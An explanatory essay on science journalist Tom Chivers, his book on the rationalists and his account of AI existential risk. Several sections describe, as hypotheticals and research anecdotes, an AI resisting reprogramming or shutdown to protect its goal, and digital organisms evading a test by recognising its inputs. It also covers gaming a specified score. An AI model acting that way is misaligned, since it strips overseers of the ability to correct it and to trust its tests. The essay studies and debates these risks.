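# Tom Chivers on AI risk and the rationalists

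## Who Tom Chivers is and how he came to write about AI risk

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist. His first book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), introduces general readers to the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It also portrays the rationalists, the people who have pressed that argument hardest. They are a loose community, centred on the website LessWrong and related blogs, that studies human reasoning and worries about advanced AI. Chivers has placed himself on the community's fringe. Since the book came out, he has continued to discuss AI risk in print, in interviews and on a podcast. His 2024 book, *Everything Is Predictable*, is about Bayes' theorem, which matters a great deal to the rationalists and gives the rule for how far new evidence should change the probability given to a claim.

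Three terms come up throughout his work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. None existed when he wrote the book, and his subject is what might happen if somebody built one. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, whether by buying malaria nets or trying to prevent catastrophes. Its membership overlaps heavily with the rationalists'.

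In Ian Leslie's *FLASHPOINTS #10* (2023), an interview for Leslie's newsletter, Chivers takes "existential risk" to mean either human extinction or something equally bad, with humanity "locked into a completely terrible state forever" and its potential gone. People often use the phrase loosely for anything very bad, but he holds to this definition quite strictly. He thinks climate change is very unlikely to qualify. As he reads the mainstream forecasts, it will make the world much worse than it would otherwise have been, but the median person in 2100 will still be better off than the median person in 2000. He allows that the forecasts could be badly wrong. Nuclear war, as he understands it, would leave survivors. An engineered pandemic could meet the definition, and in his view so could AI.

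### From the Telegraph to a book proposal

Chivers studied philosophy and worked in newspapers before writing about AI risk, and had no background in computing. According to The Transmitter's contributor biography, *Tom Chivers*, he grew up in Oxford, earned a first-class degree in philosophy at the University of Liverpool, and then completed a master's degree at the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. He joined the Daily Telegraph in 2007 and wrote comment and features there for seven years, then worked as a science writer at BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018.

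Chivers says he already knew a little about the academic study of existential risk when he reviewed *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph in about 2014. In the book, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explained at length why a machine much cleverer than people might be very hard to control. Chivers recalls that most of the press missed the point and brought up Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. His review was evidently better, because some rationalists emailed him about it. He got talking to them and began reading what they read: Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays, the Sequences, and Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. He came across effective altruism around the same time.

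By 2016, Chivers was at BuzzFeed. That year AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Chivers wrote about the match and, for the article, asked Yudkowsky whether it was a step towards superintelligence. A literary agent then invited Chivers to lunch and suggested a book.

Chivers's sources approached him first, because they thought he had understood a book they admired. That is relevant when judging how he writes about them. He still didn't have full access to the community, and both Yudkowsky and Alexander were guarded with him. He went to some meetings, where one member, Paul Crowley, looked after him.

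### The rationalists

Chivers traces the group's history through a mailing list, an institute and a series of websites, with Yudkowsky at the centre of most of it. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who taught himself the subject and has no degree. In the early 2000s he ran an email list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a person finds ideas about future technology. People at level zero are comfortable with the technology already around them. The list was for people at level four, who can talk calmly about superintelligence transforming the world.

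By then Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its original purpose, in 2000, was to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that such a capable mind would also be good. Within a few years he came to believe that intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people, and that somebody had to work out how to make it care before anyone built it. The institute turned to that problem, which researchers now call alignment.

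Yudkowsky found it slow work to convince other people. He decided that they were wrong about AI because they reasoned badly in general, and that he would have to start there. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of blog posts on probability, cognitive bias, evolution, language and ethics that became the Sequences. He published the early ones on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a site where anyone could post and readers voted posts up or down, and the Sequences became its founding text. Historically, at least, the community's interest in how to estimate a probability or notice one's own excuses grew out of its worry about AI.

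The Sequences are very long, which has always limited their audience. The futurist David Wood shares the worry about superintelligence and often quotes Yudkowsky in talks. But in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019), his review of Chivers's book, he admits that he has opened LessWrong articles many times over the years and lost focus long before the main point.

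LessWrong declined in the first half of the 2010s. Yudkowsky stopped posting there regularly, other well-known contributors left to write on their own blogs, and discussion thinned out until a new team rebuilt the site in 2017 and 2018. The most popular of those blogs was Slate Star Codex, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under his first and middle names, started in 2013. He wrote about medicine, statistics and politics as well as AI, in a funnier and more approachable style than Yudkowsky's, and many readers met rationalist ideas there without reading the Sequences. When Chivers began reading, LessWrong was past its first peak, and the community he set out to describe was spread over personal blogs, meet-ups and a few organisations. One of these, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs courses in the group's methods of thinking and appears at several points in his book.

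### The 2019 book and its titles

Chivers has said that *The AI Does Not Hate You* is about both the idea of AI as a threat to humanity and the rationalists themselves, "a fascinating group of truth-seekers and weirdos". Hachette, the publisher, says the book explains why the rationalists fear an AI apocalypse, and why they might be right or wrong.

The title shortens a line of Yudkowsky's that begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" and goes on to say that a human body consists of atoms the machine could use for something else. His point is that a superintelligence pursuing its own goal could do great harm without malice, much as a builder can kill the ants on a building site without having anything against them. Chivers spends a good part of the book explaining how a machine might end up with such a goal.

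The book's title changed more than once, and each version emphasises one of its two subjects. Before publication, The Transmitter's biography of Chivers called it *The Rationalists: Artificial intelligence and the geeks who want to save the world*. Weidenfeld & Nicolson (W&N), a British imprint of Hachette, published it in 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a line from Yudkowsky. It later became *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, which alludes to Douglas Adams and restores "geeks" to the subtitle. The literary agency Janklow & Nesbit UK, on its page *Tom Chivers*, dates this version to 2021, also from W&N, and lists it as a separate work. It is the same book, since Chivers's own website, *Tom Chivers*, gives *The AI Does Not Hate You* as its original title. Chivers wrote this account of the rationalists before 2020, so the later date does not indicate later reporting.

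The Times named the book one of its science books of the year. Wood's review is more useful than most because he already knew the material. He called the book friendly, fair-minded and "(occasionally) critical", and estimated that about half of it was familiar, another 30% filled gaps, and perhaps a fifth was new. It did not change his mind on anything, so for someone already persuaded, its value lay mainly in condensing a scattered and long-winded literature into short chapters. His review is weaker evidence on whether the ideas deserve attention, since he had accepted the main one before reading the book.

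### Statistics, newsletters and the podcast

Chivers went freelance in 2018 and became science editor of UnHerd, an online magazine of comment and ideas. His next book, *How to Read Numbers* (2021), is a guide to how statistics in the news mislead. He wrote it with his cousin David Chivers, an economist at Durham University, after they had complained to each other about a badly handled number in a news story. The book shares some ideas with his AI book. One chapter covers Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the AI book, Chivers uses the same law to explain how an AI could do what it was told and still go wrong. Another passage shows how Bayes' theorem changes the meaning of a positive Covid test, which he also wrote about for the Observer in the spring of 2021. He published a whole book on Bayes three years later.

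Most of his awards are for this side of his work. The Royal Statistical Society gave him its prize for statistical excellence in journalism in 2018 and 2020, and the Association of British Science Writers named him science writer of the year in 2021.

In February 2022 he moved to the i, a national daily newspaper, as Ahmed reported in *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer* (2022). By April 2023, when Leslie interviewed him, he was writing Flagship, the daily newsletter of Semafor, a news company that had started publishing the previous autumn. His undated website lists him as Flagship's lead writer.

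Since July 2023 he has also hosted a podcast, originally called The Studies Show, with Stuart Ritchie. Ritchie is a Scottish psychologist who used to lecture at King's College London and wrote *Science Fictions* (2020), a book about fraud, bias and hype in research. In each episode they go through the research on a disputed scientific question, such as whether smartphones harm teenagers or whether exercise relieves depression. Chivers and Ritchie's *The Science Fictions Podcast* (2025) announced in September 2025 that they were renaming the show after Ritchie's book. It also said the podcast now carried the brand of Works in Progress, a magazine about human progress that had long sponsored it. Both men were still hosting it in 2026, and radio.at's *Science Fictions* lists 145 episodes, the latest from 11 August.

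AI risk is a small part of that output, but one episode, in September 2023, was entirely about it. Ritchie played a sceptic about the AI apocalypse and cross-examined Chivers, who made the case for worrying. The episode notes, reproduced in Play Podcasts' *Science Fictions*, link to a survey of AI researchers and several sceptical pieces, including a *Nature* editorial that called talk of AI doomsday a distraction.

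Ritchie now works in communications at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had joined by 9 January 2024, when he posted about it on X. The podcast was still advertising his science journalism at the i on 21 November 2023, so he probably changed jobs around the turn of the year, a few months after the AI episode. He describes himself on Bluesky as "Comms at Anthropic", and his author page at Works in Progress also names Anthropic as his employer.

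The job is no secret, though the podcast's written notes do not always mention it where one might expect. When Semafor sponsored an episode in October 2024, the notes, collected in Play Podcasts' *Science Fictions*, said that the company "happen to be Tom's employer". Three months later, the hosts devoted an episode to conflicts of interest and asked whether scientists should be much more open about where their money comes from. The notes for that episode link to an article Chivers wrote for Nature about psychologists who do not declare their outside earnings, but they do not mention Anthropic. The notes contain only a short description and a list of links, so the hosts may well have discussed it in the hour-long episode.

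Anthropic builds the kind of system Chivers's book is about and has a commercial interest in how the public thinks about AI and its dangers. A listener weighing what Chivers and Ritchie say about AI companies from 2024 onwards would want to know that Ritchie works there. Chivers does not, and Ritchie's job does not affect the book, which came out in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed and more than four years before Ritchie changed jobs.

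## His explanation of why AI could be dangerous

Chivers thinks the danger is that an AI will do exactly what people told it to do. Its makers give it a goal that only roughly matches what they want. Making the AI more intelligent doesn't fix the mismatch, and an AI that plans ahead has a reason to stop anyone else from fixing it. If it is also very capable, it could kill people without any ill will. Chivers took these ideas from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the people he interviewed. His own contribution is mostly to explain them through examples.

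### Programs that hit the target and missed the point

In his 2023 interview with Leslie, Chivers starts with two products of digital evolution. In this technique, a programmer writes a formula for scoring designs and leaves the designing to the computer. The computer generates many candidates, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the process for many generations.

Chivers says researchers wanted something that would travel from one point to another, and got a tall tower with weights on top that fell towards its target. In the other case, programs played noughts and crosses on a huge board. One program chose a square trillions of places away. Its opponents crashed because they couldn't hold such a large board in memory, so it won by default.

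*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes both stories, which are much older than the paper, among 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep up their speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature use up the energy of its starting posture before scoring began. His version had no weights. Chivers may have confused it with a later experiment on jumping, which produced a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole.

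The noughts-and-crosses match took place in 1997, in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Players needed five in a row on an infinitely large board, and most students entered conventional search programs. One entry was a neural network that could encode moves with enormous coordinates. It evolved to make a very distant move immediately, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move and ran out of memory.

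Most of these discrepancies are harmless, but Chivers's claim that the program "realised" its trick would work is misleading. The network did not foresee that its opponents would crash. It made distant moves, those moves won, and the selection process kept copying the networks that made them. The case is good evidence that a strong search for high scores will find ways of scoring that nobody intended, but it is not evidence of a machine scheming against its makers.

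It also can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. They think a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in their field. Usually somebody noticed and changed the formula. Another anecdote in the collection is closer to what worries Chivers, because the organisms evolved to get past the check itself. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from getting any faster at copying themselves. His system paused at each mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying. Certain tasks sped up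 their copying, and when Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking whole lineages.

Chivers connects his two cases to Goodhart's law, which he illustrates with English schools. In his example, the government wants better schools, so it rewards them for the number of pupils who get grades A to C at GCSE, the exams taken at about 16. That number had been a fairly good guide to how well a school was doing, but teachers now concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D and neglect those safely above or far below it. Teachers know what the target is for, and most of them took the job because they care about children. Chivers argues that if they still end up pursuing the number, there is less reason to expect better of a machine that may not care about children at all.

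### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

People often ask Chivers why such a clever AI would not realise that its makers meant something else. He answers that it might well realise, but that this would make no difference, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. His answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A superintelligence could run a paperclip factory and care only about the number of paperclips.

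The thesis is only that a brilliant machine with a stupid goal is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. To argue that this is likely, Chivers relies on his other claim, that human wishes are hard to express in a formula. In his example, people ask an AI to rid the world of cancer. It finds curing cancer difficult and hacking nuclear missile controls easy, so it gets the number of cancer cells to zero by killing everyone. Chivers calls the example silly, and it is also dated, because present-day language models can interpret such a request correctly. This does not refute him, since a model can understand what people mean without caring about it. But that understanding lets developers try to train a model to act on what people mean, which nobody could do with Sims's blocks.

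In *AI*, a *Church Times* extract from the book, Chivers (2019) then argues that an AI with a bad goal would not drop it later, and he uses some decision theory to explain why. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score. For each possible action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

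Chivers uses the example of Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song will make him steer onto the rocks. Chivers gives him 10 points for getting home to Ithaca, 0 for running aground, and 1 more for hearing the song on the way. Odysseus can expect 10 points if he blocks his ears, 0 if he listens with his hands free, and 11 if he listens while tied to the mast, with a crew who can hear neither the song nor his orders. Odysseus works this out before he hears the song, using the values he has then, so he arranges for his later self to be powerless.

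The broom in Disney's *Fantasia* is in the same position. Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants it to fill a cauldron with water and then cannot make it stop. If the broom were an AI of this kind, it would judge every possible future by whether the cauldron was full. A future in which somebody had rewritten its goal would score badly, because a broom without that goal would probably not fill the cauldron. It would therefore resist reprogramming for the same reason that it resists Mickey's axe. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019), a leading article on the book, treats the brooms as a sign of what could go wrong if programmers overlook "even one eventuality". Chivers has a harder problem in mind, because programmers constantly overlook things and fix them later, and his broom would try to stop them.

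Paul Crowley, the rationalist who looked after Chivers at meetings, uses chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, valued winning at chess if it valued anything. Crowley imagines a successor that has turned Jupiter into a computer to play better, and that begins to suspect that something in the universe matters more than chess. It would try to stop itself from ever having that thought again, because it would win fewer games if it stopped valuing chess. Chivers finds this less strange than it sounds. If someone proposed to change his values so that he wouldn't mind losing his children, and then take them away, he would fight it, however contented his future self might be.

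He also reports two views on whether an AI's goal should stay fixed. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, told him that a stable goal is the first step in making an AI safe, and that it is probably achievable. Chivers adds that a cancer-curing machine that switched to ornithology after three days would be useless at best. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation funds AI safety research, asked him to imagine a world-dominating AI that had fixed the values of 1800 for ever. A stable goal helps only if it is the right one to begin with, and perhaps not even then if people's idea of what is right keeps changing.

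One long-standing rationalist who reviewed the book thought this chapter explained well why a simple AI would keep its most basic goal, but was less sure about an AI with complicated, human-like goals. The reviewer also wondered whether the Sirens change what Odysseus values or only mislead him about what will happen if he steers towards them. The distinction matters for AI. An AI that is wrong about the facts has every reason to accept a correction, because better information helps it reach its goal. The problem Chivers describes arises only when the correction is to the goal itself, and in a mind with many half-formed aims it can be hard to tell whether a correction changes its goals or only its beliefs about the facts.

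### The number in its brain

Chivers told Leslie that an AI cares about "what maximises the number in its brain". This description fits the broom, and it roughly fits a chess program whose programmers wrote down how to score a position. Whether it fits the neural networks behind current AI is much less clear, because their makers train them and do not write their goals in by hand. Chivers formed his picture before language models were prominent. Chivers (2020), an UnHerd essay on why people should worry about AI, does not discuss them, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 earlier that summer.

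Chivers uses human evolution to show that a made thing need not share its maker's aims. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, so they came to enjoy things that tended to have that result, such as sex and sweet food. They care about those things themselves, and they use contraception even though they know quite well what evolution selected them for. The comparison supports Chivers's point, but it also suggests that a system trained on a score may not end up caring about the score. Sims's creatures reached the highest speed they could by falling over, whereas humans have far fewer descendants than they could.

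Alignment researchers disagree about which of these a trained network will resemble. During training, the reward changes the strengths of the network's connections, making whatever earned the reward more likely next time. After training, nobody has to calculate the reward, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Some researchers therefore expect the network to have a collection of habits and rough preferences. Others think a capable enough network would work out what earns reward and aim for that.

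Part of Chivers's argument holds either way. If networks pick up things that merely correlated with the reward, their makers cannot infer a system's aims from the formula they used, and the aims could be wrong in ways nobody thought to check. The more extreme part is weaker, because a mind with many loosely held preferences seems less likely to turn the solar system into paperclips and has less reason to defend any one preference against change.

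In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini doubts the usual account for a different reason. Living things harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue only the goals that others assign to them. Hossaini thinks the nearer and more plausible threat is that digital systems will acquire this biological kind of agency, which would not require high intelligence. The danger Chivers describes does not depend on that kind of agency. The broom in his example has no drive of its own, and protects itself only because it can't fill cauldrons if it is broken.

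### Whether other AIs could stop a bad one

An AI that goes wrong in the way Chivers describes would still have to get past everyone else, including other AIs. The rationalist reviewer thought Chivers covered almost every claim by Yudkowsky and Bostrom that a layman could follow, except that he gave only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists think they could not, because they expect that the first AI to cross some threshold of ability will gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals, perhaps by improving itself very quickly. The reviewer called this view controversial but said it might be right even if the improvement is slow.

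If one system pulls far ahead of the rest, a single badly chosen goal could be enough to cause disaster. If many systems of similar ability exist at once, a cancer-research AI that tried to hack missiles would have to defeat other AIs whose owners want their missiles left alone. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Schneier (2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects less intelligent and less belligerent machines to appear long before any truly dangerous one, and "the quite annoying machines" before those. Schneier concludes that people will see new risks coming. He still worries about catastrophe, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can affect every system of the same type.

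Brooks's point is strong against the idea that a paperclip maximiser could appear without warning. It is weaker against a system that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it, as Ofria's organisms did without any intelligence. Rival AIs are not a complete answer either, because systems built by similar methods may share the same faults. But Chivers doesn't make these replies himself, so a reader who has only his explanation will not know why the bad AI is supposed to win.

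### Science fiction and biased algorithms

Chivers told Leslie that people tend to push the subject aside because it sounds like *Terminator*, and that he can see why. His main reply is that machines only have to be competent to be dangerous, not hostile like the ones in the film. He also objects to dismissing an argument because its conclusion is strange. In the UnHerd essay, he says he rather admires people who follow their reasoning where it leads and do not "simply pull up short" once it gets weird. That objection is fair, though a weird conclusion can also be a sign that one of the premises was wrong.

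Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI scheming, seizing resources and wanting to survive reveal more about people than about language models. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience how GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, went online to hire a human. The same criticism applies to Chivers's story of a noughts-and-crosses program that "realised" how to win, but not to his underlying case, because the rival programs did crash regardless of how one describes it.

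A more hostile version is that the fear is insincere. UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) describes a formula for stirring up alarm: an entrepreneur announces how dangerous his own software is, preferably in an open letter with dozens of distinguished signatures. Companies can indeed gain from seeming to own a dangerously powerful technology. But Yudkowsky was making the argument in the early 2000s, when there was no such product to advertise, and an executive's motives don't affect whether an AI would protect its goals.

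The objection that the worry distracts from biased algorithms is more serious. After Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Malik (2022) responded in *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues*, a column that the Observer headlined "Forget sentience… the worry is that AI copies human bias". A system that learns from past human decisions can repeat the prejudices in them, and this can already affect people applying for jobs or loans. Regulators and journalists have limited time, and if they spend it on a machine that does not exist, the companies selling existing ones face less scrutiny.

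By the time Chivers spoke to Leslie, this had become a feud. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after starting work on safety at OpenAI. Until a few months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, but then he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) also describes deeply divided factions behind the public warnings, some worried about the far future, some about current chatbots and deepfakes, and some about revenue.

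Chivers treats bias as a real problem. In October 2019, UnHerd ran his article on whether to trust AI to hire and fire, under the line "Algorithms are just as biased as the humans who create them". He was more optimistic with Leslie. He said one should always ask what the algorithm is replacing, and he thinks people can generally make algorithms less racist than humans, or at least adjust them in ways that they cannot easily adjust a person. His main answer is that discussing one problem is not mad, or a distraction, just because another real problem exists.

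Chivers's logic is plainly right, but his reply does not fully answer the critics, who can accept that both problems may be real and still complain that one gets too much attention. His reply also leaves open the factual question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from bias.

His explanation of the danger gives the two camps more in common than their quarrel suggests. One of his examples is YouTube, whose recommendation system was designed to increase clicks and viewing. He says it led some people towards ever more extreme videos, which neither society nor the company wanted. Researchers dispute how large that effect was. If it happened as he describes, it was a present harm with the same cause as the toppling creatures. A hiring program that learns to imitate a prejudiced manager fits the pattern too, since it does well on the measure its makers chose without doing what they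 wanted. Someone can accept all this and still doubt that such failures will ever threaten human survival, because that depends on how capable the systems become and whether anyone can still correct them.

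## How likely he thinks catastrophe is, and how he reasons about it

In a passage from his 2019 book that the blog Marginal Revolution quoted before publication, Chivers writes that he does not think AI is "definitely going to destroy humanity", but nor does he think it "so unlikely we can ignore it". That is consistent with putting the risk at 2% or at 40%. He then says there is "a small but non-negligible probability" that people will look back and think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the LessWrong crowd saved the world. For that to be true, AI must have been heading for disaster, somebody must have prevented it, and the rationalists must deserve the credit. His probability that AI is dangerous ought therefore to be higher, though he does not say by how much.

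Much of the book follows Chivers's attempt to make up his mind. Aaronson writes in *Book Review* (2019) that Chivers was asking whether the rationalists were just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult, how much time was left if they were right, and whether he should worry about his two children. Chivers replied under the review that Aaronson had clearly understood what he was trying to do.

### Paul Crowley's remark about his children

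Paul Crowley, a rationalist and Google engineer, told Chivers, "I don't expect your children to die of old age." According to Church Times, the remark haunted Chivers, who cried during his research.

Crowley's sentence would be true if AI killed the children, but also if it helped to cure ageing. Chivers himself imagines them reaching the stars with the help of a friendly superintelligence. A person could therefore agree with Crowley and still think extinction fairly unlikely, but they would have to expect AI to transform the world within the lifetime of children already born.

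Chivers describes an exercise he used to examine his conflicting attitudes to the risk. *Book review*, written by a long-standing rationalist, identifies it as "internal double crux", a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind on a question if it turned out to be false. In an ordinary double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that is a crux for both of them. In the internal version, one person takes both sides. They state what the worried part of them believes, then what the resisting part believes, let each side admit what the other has right, and continue until they can see what the disagreement depends on. Chivers warned readers that this sounded "a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insisted that it wasn't.

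The reviewer thought Chivers described the exercise very well, but said it was perhaps 3% of what the centre teaches. The reviewer also thought Chivers had missed a connection with his own seven chapters on cognitive bias. Those chapters end by warning that knowing about biases can make people more biased, and the centre's exercises are partly an attempt to deal with that problem.

An exercise like this can show somebody why they resist a conclusion, but not whether they are wrong to. The feeling that the world will carry on much as before has usually been right. Chivers used the rationalists' own technique to question that feeling, after months of reading and talking to them, so he may have been correcting a bias or adopting one of theirs.

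### What he said in 2021 and 2023

In an interview published in 2021, Chivers said it was "up for debate" whether superintelligent AI was a serious problem, but that he found it plausible. He had written something similar in the book.

He sounded more worried when Leslie interviewed him in the spring of 2023. That week about a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Leslie suggested that AI was a bigger existential threat than climate change, and that people were wrong to give climate change more attention. "I think that's right," Chivers said. But climate change hardly counts as an existential risk under his strict definition, so AI could rank above it even with a probability well below 1%.

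His view had changed more clearly on timing. He recalled that the AI pioneer John McCarthy, asked when machines would be as clever as people, had answered somewhere between 5 and 500 years. "These days it feels closer to 5 than 500," Chivers added. He also warned that experts forecast badly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Chivers says that Leo Szilárd invented the model for a fission reactor the next day. Szilárd actually thought of the chain reaction, since nobody had discovered fission yet, but the story still shows that expert reassurance can be wrong.

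Chivers gave Leslie a range of other people's estimates. He put Gary Marcus at the sceptical end, a researcher who often says that AI is less impressive than it looks but had signed the letter. Chivers first reported Marcus as saying that *if* there was a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, it would be worth paying attention to. By the end of the answer, Chivers was presenting this as Marcus's own estimate ("he thinks 1%"). Yudkowsky, at the other end, thought humanity had already lost. Scott Alexander's figure was 33%, and Chivers said AI researchers typically gave between 5% and 15% for "very bad" outcomes, though some of them might be including disasters short of extinction.

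He used dice to make these numbers easier to picture. He said the chance of rolling three sixes in a row is less than 1%. It is 1 in 216, or just under 0.5%, so a 1% risk is about twice as likely. He also said that many people he takes seriously think the danger is at least as likely as rolling double ones. That is a 1 in 36 chance, or 2.8%. The comparison was cautious, because the researchers' range he had just quoted is roughly two to five times as high. Alexander's 33% is the chance of rolling a five or a six with one die.

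That September, Chivers and Ritchie each defended an assigned side in The Studies Show's podcast episode *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), so it is better evidence of how well Chivers knew the arguments than of how confident he was in them.

### Pascal's mugging and where he gives his money

Asked in the 2021 interview whether work on existential risk was the most important thing anyone could do, Chivers said the case for it was legitimate "if you follow the maths through". The maths comes from Bostrom, who estimated that at least ten thousand trillion people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average. This is a typical argument for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

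Chivers was sympathetic to this reasoning, but it reminded him of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to justify an absurd choice. In his telling, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so the stranger offers a billion times as much, or a trillion. Suppose the wallet holds £50 and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is honest. Any promise above £50 billion then has an expected value greater than what you would hand over, and the stranger can always promise more. Chivers called this obviously silly, and wondered whether people were falling for the same thing with AI safety.

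A reader of the interview rightly objected that Pascal's mugging is about far smaller probabilities, of around one in a trillion or less. The lowest estimate Chivers gave Leslie was 1%, which is ten billion times as large. People buy insurance against risks much smaller than 1%, and nobody calls that a Pascal's mugging. The argument also doesn't need trillions of future people, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive now is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths.

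Chivers had a separate reason for donating to causes other than AI safety, and the objection doesn't apply to it. He gives to effective altruist causes through GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and he is happy for the money to go to malaria prevention and deworming. He thinks AI safety research is important. But an extra £100 can do almost nothing to reduce even a large risk, and he doubts that his own donation would make a difference to a large research institute the way it would in the fight against malaria.

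Effective altruists would reply that a small chance of making a large difference still counts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a billion dollars of AI research would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar contributed equally. Then $5,000, roughly what GiveWell thinks it costs to save a life with malaria nets, would cut the risk by 1 in 20 million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 400 lives on average. AI research would save fewer lives per dollar than nets only if it were more than 400 times less effective than assumed, and nobody knows whether it is.

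The money might not even help. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) points out that Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky critical in his decision to start OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founding safety goals stemmed from Yudkowsky's work. If the effort to prevent dangerous AI also helped create the leading AI companies, it could have raised or lowered the risk. Malaria nets are much less likely to backfire. Chivers doesn't make this argument, but it supports his choice better than Pascal's mugging does.

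### What the surveys of experts measure

Chivers often supports his case with surveys of AI researchers. Church Times said in its leading article on the book that about one fifth of researchers believe human-level AI would result in existential catastrophe. This is probably a misreading of a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. The average could be 18% even if no respondent thought catastrophe was likely.

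By 2023 Chivers had newer figures. The notes to The Studies Show link to a 2022 survey by Katja Grace, who runs a research project called AI Impacts. She contacted more than 4,000 researchers, and 738 answered. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The average was higher, at 14%, because a minority gave very high answers. Both figures fall within the 5% to 15% range that Chivers had given Leslie.

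Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. According to The Week's *The god in the machine*, the researchers gave a 50% chance that a system would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Chivers had told Leslie that the equivalent date in an older survey was 2065. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in Grace's survey of the year before, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. The answers depended heavily on the wording. When Grace's team asked some researchers when machines could do every human occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions are very similar, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about either.

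Several listeners challenged this kind of evidence in the comments on The Studies Show. One asked what a survey in 1798 would have been worth if it had found that 10% of economists agreed with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply. The same listener doubted that anyone can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand by gut feeling. Another said the AI industry had wrongly promised self-driving lorries and had an interest in exaggerating its progress. A third wondered why the hosts, who usually dismiss claims that lack good evidence, were so much gentler with this one.

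These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement. The surveys still support Chivers's more modest point that the worry is not confined to a few eccentrics, because many ordinary researchers gave an answer well above zero. The third listener's question is harder to answer. Researchers can test a claim about breastfeeding or psychedelics on people, but nobody can do that with extinction, which explains why the evidence is poor but doesn't make it any better.

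Another listener quoted a report that fits Chivers's interests closely. In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues held a forecasting tournament on existential risks for experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Members of both groups worked in mixed teams and saw each other's reasoning, but their forecasts hardly moved closer together.

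The superforecasters have the better record in general, but in the same tournament they gave only about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that summer. The experts had given about 9%, so they were wrong too, though less badly. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving could still be right that it won't kill everyone, but the miss weakens the case for preferring the 0.38% estimate simply because it came from superforecasters.

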